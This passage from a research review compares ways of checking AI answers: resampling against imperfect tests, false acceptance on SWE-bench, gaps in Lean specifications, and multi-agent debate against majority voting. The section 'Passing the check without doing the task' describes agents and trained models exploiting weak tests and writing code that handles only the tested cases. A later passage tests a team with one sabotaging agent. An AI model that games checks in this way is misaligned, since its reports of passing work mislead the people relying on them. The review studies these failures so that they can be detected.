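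Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, gave an early statement of this limit and tested it on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks. They used each benchmark's standard tests as the check and a much larger set of hidden tests to decide whether a program was correct. Among programs that passed the standard tests, those from weaker models failed the hidden tests more often. In many cases, a weaker model with unlimited attempts could not match a single attempt by GPT-4o, because its programs that passed the standard tests were correct less often than GPT-4o's first tries.

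Real tasks also differ in difficulty, which makes resampling worse than the table suggests. Suppose half of a system's tasks are like the 70% example and half are like the 20% one. With one attempt per task, the system returns answers to 48% of them, and 88.6% of those answers are right. If it resamples until every task has an answer, accuracy falls to 83.0%, because answers to the easy tasks tend to pass the check sooner and later answers come increasingly from the hard ones.

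Stroebl and colleagues observed this effect in four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families. Each model gained one point for a right answer that passed and lost points for a wrong one. When the penalty was four points, the best limit on attempts was five or fewer for all four models, even though the calculation did not penalize computing time. With a high enough penalty, the best choice was not to attempt the tasks at all.

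These calculations assume that each attempt is independent of the earlier ones. If the agent sees why its last answer failed, it may do better next time, which would raise both p and the ceiling. It may also learn more about which errors the check misses.

### How often real checks accept wrong answers

Two error rates used in this research can move in opposite directions as models get stronger. Stroebl and colleagues found that when a weaker model writes the programs, a larger share of those that pass are wrong. Iyengar used Stroebl and colleagues' HumanEval data to measure the false acceptance rate, which is the share of wrong programs that pass. Across 17 models, it rose almost in step with ability, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a small early model, to 31% for GPT-4o.

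Both findings can hold at once because a weak model writes many more wrong programs. Suppose every correct program passes. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its wrong programs pass, 3.3% of its accepted programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and only 1.5% of its wrong programs pass, 11.9% of its accepted programs are wrong. The strong model's wrong programs probably pass more often because their mistakes are subtler and simple tests miss them. A false acceptance rate measured with one model may therefore be far too low for its successor.

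Trained verifiers have a version of this problem that builders can correct by adjusting the passing score, which unit tests don't have. Iyengar compared how 19 trained verifiers scored wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.1 8B. With a fixed passing score, 16 of them accepted the larger model's wrong answers more often. After Iyengar reset the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its right answers passed, only 9 did.

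Model judges did much worse than the check in the worked example. Iyengar analysed eight judges' verdicts on answers to MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, and found that on average a judge accepted 93% of right answers and 51% of wrong ones. At those rates, if 70% of the answers were right before judging, only about 81% of the accepted answers would be right. A majority vote over nine calls to randomly chosen judges raised acceptance of right answers to 95.5%, but also of wrong ones to 53.4%. A third of the wrong answers were accepted by at least six of the eight judges, so asking again mostly repeated the mistake. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, nine calls cut acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter and improved the results. The judged answers came from Llama 3.1 70B, which is well behind current models.

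For larger programming jobs, most measurements come from SWE-bench, in which agents repair reported problems in open-source projects and the developers' own tests check the repairs. *What's in a Benchmark?* (2026) cites a study of three systems on SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened version, in which an average of 7.8% of passing repairs were wrong. The false acceptance rate is instead the share of wrong repairs that pass. If 60 of 100 repairs pass and 7.8% of those are wrong, about 5 of the 45 wrong repairs have passed, or roughly one in ten.

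The quality of the tests makes a large difference. *UTBoost* (2025) identified 26 tasks in SWE-bench Verified and 23 in an easier version, SWE-bench Lite, where the tests were too weak. Extra tests showed that, among repairs that had passed the original tests, 15.7% were wrong on the Verified tasks and 28.4% on the Lite tasks. These figures are worse than the benchmark average because the tasks were selected for weak tests. By contrast, *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) examined 216 repairs to short programs that passed the tests but differed from the known solution, and found only four wrong. The paper's explanation is that a debugging agent starts from a nearly correct program, so the tests only have to catch small errors.

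Software maintainers apply a stricter standard than any of these tests. For METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three of the benchmark's projects reviewed 296 AI-written repairs without knowing who had written them. They accepted only 68% of a sample of human repairs that the projects had already adopted. Even after an adjustment for that, they would have rejected roughly half of the AI repairs that passed the tests. Some of the rejected repairs didn't solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the agents, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to comments.

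### A check tests only what it encodes

Much of the gap between passing a test and doing the job comes from the specification, which states precisely what counts as success. In *Patch correctness in automated program repair*, Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) call a repair plausible if it passes a particular set of tests and correct if it meets the requirement those tests are meant to check. In their audit of 39 sources, they treat tests as a finite sample of the intended behaviour.

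*SWE-ABS* (2026) distinguishes two ways that sample can fall short. With a coverage gap, the tests never run the part of the program that the repair changed. With a semantic blind spot, they run it but accept behaviour that is only superficially right. For the charity, a test might confirm that the ten-year total equals the sum of the lines in the cost table. It would miss a repair bill left out of the table, which is a coverage gap. It would also pass a table that lists the installation twice, which is a semantic blind spot, because it checks the sum but not what the lines mean.

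More tests help only if their expected results are right. An agent that misunderstands a task and then writes its own tests will repeat the misunderstanding in the tests. Suppose an agent is calculating when a charity's lease ends. If it assumes the lease began when the charity signed it, but the lease actually began the day the charity moved in, the agent's wrong end date will pass its own test. Rerunning that test adds no evidence that the date is right.

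A specification can also be too narrow. Wu and colleagues cite a study of 177 repairs that reviewers judged correct, 45 of which differed textually from the developers' solution. A check that required the same text would have rejected all 45. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* notes that tests from real projects can be too strict because developers wrote them to confirm one particular change, and another valid solution may fail them. Making a check stricter can therefore lower s along with f.

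Even a proof checker can't confirm that a formal statement means what its author intended. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a mathematicians' blog post, gives an example with Fermat's Last Theorem. The theorem is that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when a, b and c are positive whole numbers and n is at least 3. A short Lean version looks right but applies to all natural numbers, which in Lean include zero, and is therefore false, since 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, although no valid proof of it can exist. A mistake that makes the statement easier to prove than the author intended is more dangerous, because a valid proof may then establish much less than readers think.

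An expert can usually find such a slip in a short statement by reading it. But by November 2026, a single theorem in an AI-written library could depend on thousands of lines of definitions. Xena gives the example of the classification of finite simple groups, whose formal statement relies on about 5,600 lines of crucial definitions. Xena reports meeting nobody who claimed to have checked all the difficult ones carefully. The best evidence that the definitions are right is that the proof succeeded, since a wrong definition would often make the theorem false and so impossible to prove.

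### What OpenAI's withdrawn papers show

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal AI model, with progress on 372 mathematics problems. It withdrew three manuscripts the next day. According to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026), a sign error invalidated an argument in one paper and a construction that the other two depended on.

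About 45% of the 722 papers came with Lean code, but Xena reports that the three withdrawn papers had none, so Lean did not approve a faulty proof. Fully formalizing the argument would have exposed a sign error that broke it, because the step that depended on the wrong sign would have failed the check.

The withdrawals are weak evidence that the Lean code kept errors out of the other papers. All three withdrawn papers failed because of a single mistake. If that mistake had occurred in a randomly chosen paper, there would have been a 55% chance that the paper had no Lean code.

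The release is better evidence of the specification gap. Of 290 theorems that came with Lean code, the code for around 38 doesn't state the paper's main result. One paper presents a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the accompanying code proves only a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI never claimed that the code covered every main result, but a reader who sees only that a paper "comes with a Lean proof" could easily assume that the main result was covered.

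### Passing the check without doing the task

An agent can exploit a weak check without intending to deceive. A system that generates many answers and keeps the first one that passes is searching for anything the check accepts, including wrong answers. Wu and colleagues describe earlier research on automatic program repair in which wrong repairs that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by orders of magnitude. When the search could consider more kinds of repair, it found fewer correct ones because it stopped at wrong ones that passed earlier.

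Training can have the same effect. Developers who reward a model whenever its answer passes reinforce whatever made it pass, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that the model may learn to exploit the check's weaknesses rather than solve the task. Instructions matter too, because an agent told to make the tests pass can comply by writing a program that handles only the tested cases.

Builders can reduce the problem by keeping the check out of the agent's reach. Wu and colleagues describe an older experiment on repairing the PHP programming language, in which the repaired version of PHP helped to judge its own tests. A system can also hide some tests and their results until it has chosen a final answer. If an agent's work passes the visible tests much more often than the hidden ones, the agent has probably fitted its answer to the visible tests. Repairs by human beginners showed the same pattern.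 Hidden tests still need an independent author, because a model that misreads the task may build the same mistake into its tests.

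## Does debate improve on a vote?

Suppose four of the charity's five agents leave the installation cost out of the ten-year total for the heat pump, and the fifth includes it. A majority vote would adopt the wrong total. In a debate, the fifth agent can point out the omission, and the others can correct their figures. But the others might instead persuade the fifth to drop the cost. Debate improves on a vote only if it corrects the majority's answer more often than it makes it wrong. It also takes extra model calls, which the system could have used to collect more votes.

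### Two purposes of debate

Yilun Du and colleagues published the usual debate protocol in 2023. In the first round, several agents answer independently. In each later round, every agent reads the others' latest answers and reasoning, then keeps or revises its own. After the last round, the system takes a majority vote. Du and colleagues reported that, with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, debate did better than a single agent on arithmetic, factual questions and short biographies.

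An older form of debate, proposed in 2018 by Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, has two AI systems argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge. It was meant to let a weaker judge supervise stronger systems, whereas Du's protocol has a group of equals improve their own answer. Khan et al. and Kenton et al. tested debate before a judge with language models in 2024. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) reports that the clearest gains in this line of work came when the debaters had information the judge lacked, such as a text only they could read.

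One known weakness of the judged version is that a dishonest debater can spread a flaw over so many steps that an honest opponent doesn't have enough computing to find it. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras proposed prover-estimator debate to address this. One system breaks a claim into smaller claims, and the other estimates how likely each one is to be true. They proved that, under certain stability assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computing as its opponent uses. The proof concerns supervision by a judge, and it doesn't show that a group of agents will answer more questions correctly than a vote. The charity's five agents can all read the same lease, so they also lack the difference in information that helped in the 2024 experiments.

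### How much of the gain comes from voting?

Unlike a single agent, a debate among five agents collects five answers and lets the agents discuss them. To separate the effects of these two differences, Choi and colleagues compared each debate with a vote on the agents' initial answers. They used five copies of a small model on seven benchmarks covering arithmetic, school mathematics, medicine, formal logic, sentence completion, common sense, and choosing the better of two chatbot replies. In one form of debate every agent saw all the others' answers, in another each saw only some, and in a third a central agent combined them.

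With Qwen2.5-7B, a single agent averaged 72.1%, the best form of debate 73.8%, and the vote 76.9%. With Llama 3.1 8B, the figures were 62.0%, 69.9% and 72.4%. The vote used five model calls per question, while the best debates, which had two rounds of revision, used 15.

With Qwen, the vote's higher average comes entirely from arithmetic and school mathematics, where it scored 99% and 94%, compared with 76% and 88.7% for the best debate. On the other five benchmarks, the same debate averaged 70.3% and the vote 69.1%, with debate ahead on four and level on the fifth. With Llama, by contrast, the vote beat the best debate on six of the seven benchmarks.

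In debates where every agent saw all the others' responses, Qwen's average fell from 73.8% after two rounds of revision to 71.1% after three and 70.5% after five. Using larger models made little difference to the comparison between debate and voting. The best debate and the vote scored within about a point of each other with Qwen2.5-32B on two benchmarks and GPT-4 on four. But debate beat the vote on the medical questions, 84.2% to 82.4%, when the Qwen2.5-7B agents had roles such as doctor and psychologist.

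Some of the early enthusiasm for debate may come from faulty scoring. A program extracts the final answer from each agent's text, and it can mark a right answer wrong if it extracts the wrong number. On school mathematics, debate scored 75.3% and voting 67.0% under the extraction rules from Du's work. When Choi and colleagues told every agent to put its final answer in a fixed format, voting scored 94.0% and debate 88.7%.

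### Why discussion may leave the average belief unchanged

Choi and colleagues explain their results with a mathematical model based on drawing balls from an urn. Suppose an agent's urn holds ten balls, six marked with the right answer and four with a wrong one. The agent answers by drawing a ball and putting it back, so it gives the right answer 60% of the time. Five agents start with identical urns and see one another's answers. After each round, every agent adds five balls to its urn, one marked with each agent's answer, including its own.

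On average, three of the five answers are right. Each urn then holds nine right balls out of 15, which is still 60%. If four answers happen to be right, the share rises to 67%, and if only one is right, it falls to 47%. Over all the possible outcomes, weighted by how likely they are, the average is exactly 60%. For an urn of A balls with a share p marked right, and n agents,

expected new share = (pA + pn) / (A + n) = p

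The same calculation applies to every later round, so the belief in the right answer is a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value always equals its present value. More rounds therefore can't raise the expected belief either.

Voting still improves accuracy in this model. If five independent agents are each right 60% of the time, their majority is right 68.3% of the time. If they exchange answers once before voting, the majority is right 67.5% of the time. The exchange doesn't change an agent's average accuracy, but it makes the agents more likely to be wrong together, because they have all added the same balls.

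The result depends on agents giving every answer equal weight, regardless of whether it is right or how well it is argued. Suppose agents could sometimes recognise sound reasoning, so that each right answer added the equivalent of 1.5 balls. A round with three right answers and two wrong ones would then raise the right answer's share from 60% to 10.5/16.5, or about 64%. The proof also requires each agent's belief to match the average belief of the agents whose answers it sees, including itself. Identical agents that all see one another meet this condition, but other arrangements may not.

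Real agents fit the model only partly. On most benchmarks, their average accuracy barely changed between the first and fifth rounds of debate, but on formal logic it fell from 49.4% to 40.5%. These figures leave out the answers the agents gave before any discussion. A single Qwen agent solved 81.4% of the arithmetic problems on its own, while the average agent in the first round of debate solved 54.0%. The first exchange therefore seems to have made the agents less accurate, which a martingale wouldn't predict.

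Choi and colleagues tested how much a better debate could gain by using the answer key to stop agents from changing correct answers. After five rounds, accuracy on formal logic was 68.3%, compared with 50.0% for the ordinary debate. No real system has the answer key, so they also tried having agents keep or copy the majority's answer. This raised average accuracy across the seven benchmarks to 76.3% at best, slightly below the 76.9% from voting without debate.

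### What a debate has to recover

Choi's model shows what to expect when agents can't tell good arguments from bad ones. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, treat it as a limiting case and work out what a debate must do to beat the initial vote. Their formula is

gain = H × R + Pr(no correct proposal) × I − Pr(vote right) × L

It sorts questions by the agents' answers before the debate:

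- H, the recoverable headroom, is the share of questions on which at least one agent has the right answer but the vote is wrong. R is the share of these that the debate gets right.
- Pr(no correct proposal) is the share on which no agent starts with the right answer. I is the share of these that the debate gets right anyway.
- Pr(vote right) is the share on which the initial vote is right. L is the share of these that the debate gets wrong.

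Suppose the vote is right on 70 of 100 questions, a minority has the right answer on another 15, and no agent has it on the remaining 15. If R is 40%, debate corrects 6 of the questions where a minority was right. If I is 5%, it also corrects an average of 0.75 of the questions no agent had right. If L is 8%, debate turns 5.6 of the 70 right answers wrong, for a net gain of about 1.2 points. If L is 12%, it turns 8.4 wrong, for a net loss of about 1.7 points. Debate breaks even when L is about 9.6%. Because the vote was already right on most questions, a low rate of damage can cancel a high rate of recovery.

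The formula follows from the definitions, so it holds for any debate, and it is useful because each part can be measured separately. Zhao and colleagues tested four Qwen3-4B agents on five benchmarks and found that the initial vote was right 75.7% of the time and that H was 7.4%. On average across the benchmarks, debate corrected the answers to 53% of the questions in H, solved 10% of those that no agent had initially answered correctly, and changed the answer from right to wrong on 5% of those the vote had right. The net gain over the initial vote was 2.3 points.

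Recovery requires an agent to respond to the quality of an argument, and Zhao and colleagues tested whether agents do. They chose questions to which the agents had first given both right and wrong answers. They then took one agent's correct reasoning and a piece of wrong reasoning of the same length, and removed every stated answer from both. In both small models tested, on science and general-knowledge questions alike, the correct reasoning moved an agent further towards the right answer than the wrong reasoning did. These agents therefore did not count every contribution equally, contrary to the urn model's assumption.

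In another part of the experiment, three short messages, all supporting the right answer, raised accuracy from 32.5% to 65.5% on average. This result is harder to interpret, because an agent that simply follows its peers would also improve.

Agents may fail to settle on the right answer even when one of them has given it. With OLMo-3-7B, another small open model, the vote missed a right answer that at least one agent had given on between 3% and 6% of questions in one mathematics benchmark. Yet all four groups of agents were less accurate after debating than their initial votes had been.

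A longer debate can also eliminate correct answers that it was meant to recover. Across four groups of Qwen agents, the share of unanimous answers rose from 66% to 96% over five rounds, while the share of questions on which at least one agent had the right answer fell from 84% to 79%. Accuracy levelled off after two or three rounds.

### Comparing methods at a matched budget

Debate makes many more model calls than the agents' initial vote, so improving on that vote doesn't settle whether debate is worth using. A matched-budget test compares debate with a vote on as many independent answers as the debate generates. Ferreira and colleagues ran this test on 23 open models with 0.6 billion to 109 billion parameters. Three agents debated for three rounds, counting their independent first answers as a round, which produced nine answers. The control was a vote on nine independent answers from the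 same model.

A single agent scored 80.4% on average across arithmetic, school mathematics, academic knowledge and common sense, compared with 84.4% for debate and 84.8% for the nine-answer vote. Debate and voting differed clearly only on common-sense questions, where the vote scored 2.3 points higher. Each benchmark had only 100 questions, but the results cover many models, so the overall pattern is more convincing than any one model's score.

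The debates corrected more mistakes than they introduced, with agents changing from a wrong answer to a right one in 7.6% of cases and from right to wrong in 4.0%. The vote gained just as much, because its six additional independent answers also corrected many mistakes. In a separate test with ten mixed teams, most of the benefit of debate came from the first exchange. Accuracy rose from 84.6% for a vote on the first answers to 87.2% after one exchange, then stayed between 87.0% and 87.5%.

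Agents that run on different models could in principle have more to argue about. Ferreira and colleagues formed 80 teams of three different models and compared each team's debate with a nine-answer vote by the same three models. Debate scored 1.0 point lower than the vote on average, but teams of three strong models scored 0.4 points higher with debate.

Zhao and colleagues found a more favourable result for debate. They compared a vote on 20 independent answers with a debate in which four agents each answered and then revised their answers over three rounds, for a total of 16 calls. Choi's vote had a smaller budget than the debate, so a vote with an equal budget would probably have done at least as well. The table shows the main comparisons.

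| Models and study | Debate | Vote | Debate minus vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (Choi and colleagues) | 73.8% (15 calls) | 76.9% (5 calls) | −3.1 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B (Choi and colleagues) | 69.9% (15 calls) | 72.4% (5 calls) | −2.5 points |
| 23 open models (Ferreira and colleagues) | 84.4% (9 calls) | 84.8% (9 calls) | −0.4 points |
| 80 mixed teams (Ferreira and colleagues) | 88.4% (9 calls) | 89.4% (9 calls) | −1.0 point |
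| Qwen3-4B (Zhao and colleagues) | 74.8% (16 calls) | 71.6% (20 calls) | +3.2 points |
| OLMo-3-7B (Zhao and colleagues) | 60.1% (16 calls) | 58.2% (20 calls) | +1.9 points |

The two positive results are less solid than they look. Each average gives equal weight to eight sets of questions, although five have only 60 questions and the largest has 739. Most of debate's lead with Qwen3-4B comes from 60 questions about moral scenarios, on which debate scored 50% and the vote 30%. In five later runs, debate scored about 68% on the same questions, but Zhao and colleagues did not report repeat runs of the vote. If every question counts equally, debate's lead is 2.0 points with Qwen (33 more correct answers out of 1,685) and 0.5 points with OLMo (8 more).

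Zhao and colleagues also built teams of four whose members tended to get different questions right. They chose the members from hundreds of versions of each model, made by adding small random changes to its parameters. In the five repeat runs, these teams beat ordinary debate by an average of 1.0 to 2.0 points. Choosing agents with different strengths can also help a vote. With Qwen, a vote among altered versions scored 75.5%, higher than the score for ordinary debate among copies of the original model.

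### Two faults that can decide the result

Small technical limits can change which method wins. In a debate, agents read a transcript that grows every round, and a model can process only a limited amount of text at once. Ferreira and colleagues found that five models sometimes ran out of room and returned empty answers, which the scoring program marked wrong, making debate look 1.8 points worse than voting. When the researchers gave the models more room, the difference shrank to less than 0.1 points.

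Another limit, on answer length, gave debate a false advantage. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, debate led the vote by 3.2 points, which was not statistically significant. Ferreira and colleagues then discovered that eight reasoning models had been limited to 4,096 tokens, or short pieces of text, per answer. Independent agents often reached the limit before finishing, while agents in a debate could build on their peers' answers and finish sooner. With a limit ten times as high, debate trailed by 0.6 points, which was also not statistically significant.

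The same problem may have affected Zhao and colleagues' results on GPQA, where debate led by 3.2 points with Qwen and 3.8 with OLMo, because those runs also had a limit of 4,096 tokens. The limit may have mattered less there, since the models they used are not designed for very long reasoning. Rerunning the vote with a higher limit would settle whether the limit affected the results.

Debate also uses more compute than a vote, even when both produce the same number of answers. In Ferreira's tests, debate processed about 3.4 times as many tokens, mainly because the agents kept rereading one another's work.

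### Large gains on logic puzzles

One of the largest reported improvements comes from *Can LLM Agents Really Debate?* (Wu, Li and Li, 2025). Teams of agents worked on puzzles about knights, who always tell the truth, knaves, who always lie, and spies, who may do either. The agents had to identify each character's role from the characters' statements. Each agent first proposed a complete solution. The team then discussed one character at a time, and each agent could revise its view of that character before the team moved on. The team decided each role by vote, and a stronger model such as GPT-5 could break ties.

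| Characters in the puzzle | Initial vote | After debate | Average agent before | Average agent after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 17.3% | 69.3% | 35.3% | 77.1% |
| 6 | 6.0% | 46.7% | 27.1% | 55.6% |
| 8 | 3.3% | 36.0% | 22.7% | 44.9% |

Counting votes can't explain these gains, because the individual agents also became much more accurate. If the average agent's belief had been a martingale, its accuracy would have stayed about the same. But the experiment doesn't show that the agents learned from one another. Each agent had at least two extra turns per character, so a team of three took at least 24 extra turns on a four-character puzzle. An agent working alone might also do much better if it went through the characters one by one and checked each choice. The study didn't test this, and it didn't compare debate with a vote given the same budget.

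The experiment is more informative about when agents change their minds. An agent that began a round in a correct majority ended it with the right answer more than 97% of the time. When the majority was wrong, Gemini 2.5 Flash corrected itself in 34.4% of cases and GPT-5 mini in 30.0%. In one team, the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite did so in only 3.6% of cases. These corrections were rare but had the strongest association with a correct final solution.

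The format of the debate mattered less. A second pass through the characters, a different order of discussion and visible confidence scores had no statistically significant effect on accuracy. Teams did better when their first answers were more accurate or had no clear majority. A split may leave agents freer to follow the better argument because no confident, wrong majority is pressing them to agree.

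### Teams that fail to follow their experts

A vote wastes expertise when weaker agents outnumber the one with the right answer, as Kim found in panels of three models. Discussion could help if the expert's explanation led the others to correct their answers, or if they simply adopted the expert's answer.

Pappu, El and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Multi-Agent Teams Hold Experts Back* with teams of four agents that talked freely for four rounds and then voted. On benchmarks in mathematics, science and factual knowledge, teams drawn from a range of models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5, scored 6.3% to 41.1% below their best member. These are relative differences, so a 6.3% gap means a team scores about 75% when its best member scores 80%.

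The comparison sets a high standard because Pappu and colleagues define the expert separately for each question, as whichever agent does best on it. A builder usually can't know which agent that is, so the researchers also tried telling the team who the expert was, and used an automated method to find instructions that would encourage the others to defer. The teams still fell short of the expert.

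To study the cause, the researchers used exercises from research on human teams. In one, a group stranded on the moon ranks 15 items by usefulness for survival, and NASA's ranking is the correct answer. This let the researchers give one agent all the expert information and measure how far the team's ranking was from NASA's. Telling the agents which of them was the expert improved the results only modestly, so most of the loss came from failing to use the expert's knowledge. The agents tended to average the expert's view with everyone else's. For example, if the expert ranked an item first and another agent ranked it ninth, they might settle on fifth. Teams that compromised more did worse, and so did larger teams.

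In earlier research, human teams generally matched their expert once they knew who it was. The agents in the survival exercises were Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, both small and now old, so the details may not hold for newer models. But teams with stronger models also failed to match their experts on the benchmarks.

The tendency to compromise had one advantage. When Pappu and colleagues told one agent to sabotage the team, performance hardly fell. A team that gives little weight to any single member is harder for a bad member to mislead, but it also makes less use of a good one. These experiments compared teams with their best member rather than with a vote, but they do show that several rounds of discussion don't reliably fix the problem of outvoted experts.

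### Do the results apply to stronger models?

Most of the matched-budget evidence comes from small open models, and none of these studies made a matched comparison on a leading model from late 2026. There is reason to expect debate to work better with stronger models, since they may be better at recognising a good argument, which would raise R and lower L. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, the stronger models were much more likely to abandon a wrong majority. Zhao and colleagues found no improvement from debate with Qwen2.5-3B but a steady one with the newer Qwen3-4B, although the two models differ in more than their ability to judge arguments.

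Stronger models also leave debate less to correct, because H tends to shrink as the vote becomes more accurate. If all the agents share the remaining mistakes, none of them starts with the right answer, and they have to find it during the debate, as they would on the mathematics problems that all of Chen's models missed. Models that reason at length before answering may also get some of the benefits of debate on their own, by trying several approaches and checking for mistakes. Ferreira and colleagues chose small models partly because the strongest ones get nearly everything right on the standard tests, which makes any benefit from debate hard to see.

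The likely effect of debate is small, which makes it hard to measure on any model. In the worked example with a net gain of 1.2 points, debate changes a wrong answer to a right one on 6.75% of questions and does the reverse on 5.6%. With 300 test questions, the standard error of the net gain is about 2 points, so chance could easily hide the gain or turn it into an apparent loss. A test would need about 3,700 questions for the gain to be twice its standard error. A builder with a few hundred questions can tell whether debate makes a large difference on a particular task, but not whether it raises or lowers accuracy by a point.

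## Which method suits factual answers?

Putting factual questions to a vote, as is usually advised, removes the mistakes that differ between agents but not the ones they share. If one of five agents reading a charity's boiler lease copies the end date as 13 March instead of 31 March, the other four will outvote it. But if the charity later signed an amendment that changed the date, and the agents have only the original lease, all five will agree on the old date and can't correct it without the amendment.

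### Slips and stable errors

Asking one model the same question several times shows which kind of error it tends to make. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, drew eight answers per question from open models and measured how often two wrong answers to the same question match. If n answers are wrong, and n_a of them give the particular wrong answer a, the chance that two of the wrong answers match is

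C = Σ n_a(n_a − 1) / (n(n − 1)), summed over the different wrong answers

For example, if six of eight answers are wrong and five of those six give the same date, C is (5 × 4)/(6 × 5), or 67%.

On MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning with up to ten options per question, two wrong answers from Qwen3-8B matched 75% of the time when the model reasoned before answering and 60% when it didn't. Random choices among nine wrong options would match 11% of the time. On competition mathematics, where the answer is a number, the figures were 26% and 14%. Part of the gap between the two tests comes from the format, since a list of options leaves fewer possible wrong answers. The model made fewer errors when it reasoned, but the errors that remained were harder to remove by voting.

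When a model's most common answer to a question is wrong, voting lowers the chance of getting the right one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 50% of the time. A vote over 64 answers is then right only about 3% of the time. Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, found that this is common on the 198 science questions of GPQA Diamond. Voting over 64 answers lowered the chance of a right answer on 56.6% of the questions for Qwen2.5-7B and 65.7% for Llama 3 8B. Average accuracy still rose slightly, from 34.2% to 36.9% for Qwen and from 27.3% to 31.3% for Llama, because a few questions gained a lot.

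A unanimous vote can be wrong, and a system that consults sources only when answers differ will leave those errors unchecked. Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*, studied a medical system of this kind, which draws eight answers from one model and searches for documents only if they disagree. With Qwen3-8B, all eight answers agreed on 59% of questions in the MedQA benchmark, and 13.4% of those unanimous answers were wrong. On a much harder set written for experts, 79% of the unanimous answers were wrong.

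### Fifteen models on Colombian law

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* tested 15 models in October 2026 on 305 multiple-choice questions with four options each. Each model answered every question once, without web access. Although the models came from many different companies, those that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. The 15 models' vote scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro.

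At least one model chose the right option on 98.4% of the questions. The paper concludes that the models collectively know the answer, but the figure doesn't show that, because at least one of fifteen people guessing at random among four options would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵).

The figure is more useful as an upper limit for a check that chooses among the models' answers. At least one of the 15 models was right on each of 300 questions, while the vote was right on about 257 and the best model on 276. To get all 300 right, a source-based check would have to overrule the vote on 43 questions without overturning any of its correct results. It would have to rely on the text of the law, because only one model might have chosen the right option.

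Source documents would probably settle three of the hardest questions. Two depended on a government resolution that the models did not have, and the third on a 2024 court ruling that was probably too recent for their training data. Documents would not settle a question on which legal scholars disagree, or one with a faulty answer option that read "thirty percent (10%)".

The case for looking things up is stronger for questions that require written answers. Of the ten such questions that the models answered worst, three asked for the name of the magistrate behind a ruling and four for the number of an article in a 2022 statute. A person with the ruling or statute open could answer any of these seven in seconds.

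### Does discussion help with facts?

Agents might answer factual questions better if they talk until they agree. Kaesberg and colleagues had three agents with expert roles discuss each question, and varied only the rule for settling on an answer. As noted earlier, Llama 3 8B agents averaged 2.8 points higher on knowledge tests when they reached agreement through discussion than when they voted, but 13.2 points higher on reasoning tests when they voted. The table breaks down these averages and adds results for the larger Llama 3 70B, including a single 70B agent told to reason step by step.

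| Test | 8B, vote | 8B, discussed agreement | 70B, vote | 70B, discussed agreement | 70B, single agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (knowledge) | 51.7 | 54.0 | 73.8 | 72.7 | 75.5 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 31.1 | 36.0 | 54.6 | 57.2 | 60.8 |
| GPQA (knowledge) | 29.7 | 31.0 | 44.6 | 45.2 | 45.9 |
| SQuAD 2.0 (reasoning) | 56.7 | 43.6 | 69.9 | 56.4 | 68.0 |
| StrategyQA (reasoning) | 58.6 | 58.4 | 80.5 | 79.5 | 78.2 |
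| MuSR (reasoning) | 54.8 | 28.4 | 59.6 | 60.9 | 66.8 |

The scores are percentages of right answers, except on SQuAD 2.0, where they measure how closely the wording matches a reference answer. The voting columns show average scores across three voting rules, and the agreement columns show average scores across three thresholds.

Voting's 13.2-point lead on reasoning is the average of its leads on three datasets: 26.4 points on MuSR, a set of murder mysteries, 13.1 on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.2 on StrategyQA. The MuSR lead disappeared with the 70B model, and Kaesberg and colleagues attribute that lead to the smaller model's failure to follow the prompt. The SQuAD lead persisted, but finding an answer in a passage, or recognising that the passage has none, is closer to looking up a fact than to solving a mystery. With the 8B model, voting did better when the passage contained an answer, and reaching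 agreement through discussion did better when it didn't.

The advantage of reaching agreement through discussion over voting is no more certain on knowledge tests. With the 70B model, it shrank to 0.7 points on average and reversed on MMLU, and the single agent beat both methods on all three tests. Some of the difference between the methods may also come from the length of the discussion, because agents had to discuss for three rounds before voting but took 1.4 rounds on average to reach agreement.

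### When one agent has read something false

Agents that look things up can bring a false claim into the group. In *Misinformation Propagation in Benign Multi-Agent Systems*, Becker, Wahle and colleagues (2026) gave a misleading passage to one, two or all three agents in a group. They compared a debate with a vote among three agents that received the same passages but did not talk to each other. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, GLM-4.7-Flash and GPT-OSS-120B on questions about facts, common sense and moral judgement.

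When one agent was misinformed, debate was never significantly better than a vote without discussion. On the moral questions, it was 7 to 12 points worse when the debate ended in a vote. Two well-informed agents can outvote the misinformed one if nobody talks, but in a debate it may persuade one of them.

The misinformed agent had more influence because it disagreed more often. Agents that disagreed with it were no more likely to adopt its answer than any other dissenter's. Speaking order also mattered. Other agents adopted its answer in 24% to 62% of cases when it spoke last, and in at most 17% when it spoke first.

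When two or three agents had read the false passage, debate beat the silent vote by up to 24 points, although it helped Llama 3.3 on only some tasks. But when all three had read it, debate scored 16 to 45 points below a single agent that had read nothing. Becker and colleagues used passages that two models had judged likely to mislead, so an ordinary error in a document would probably do less damage.

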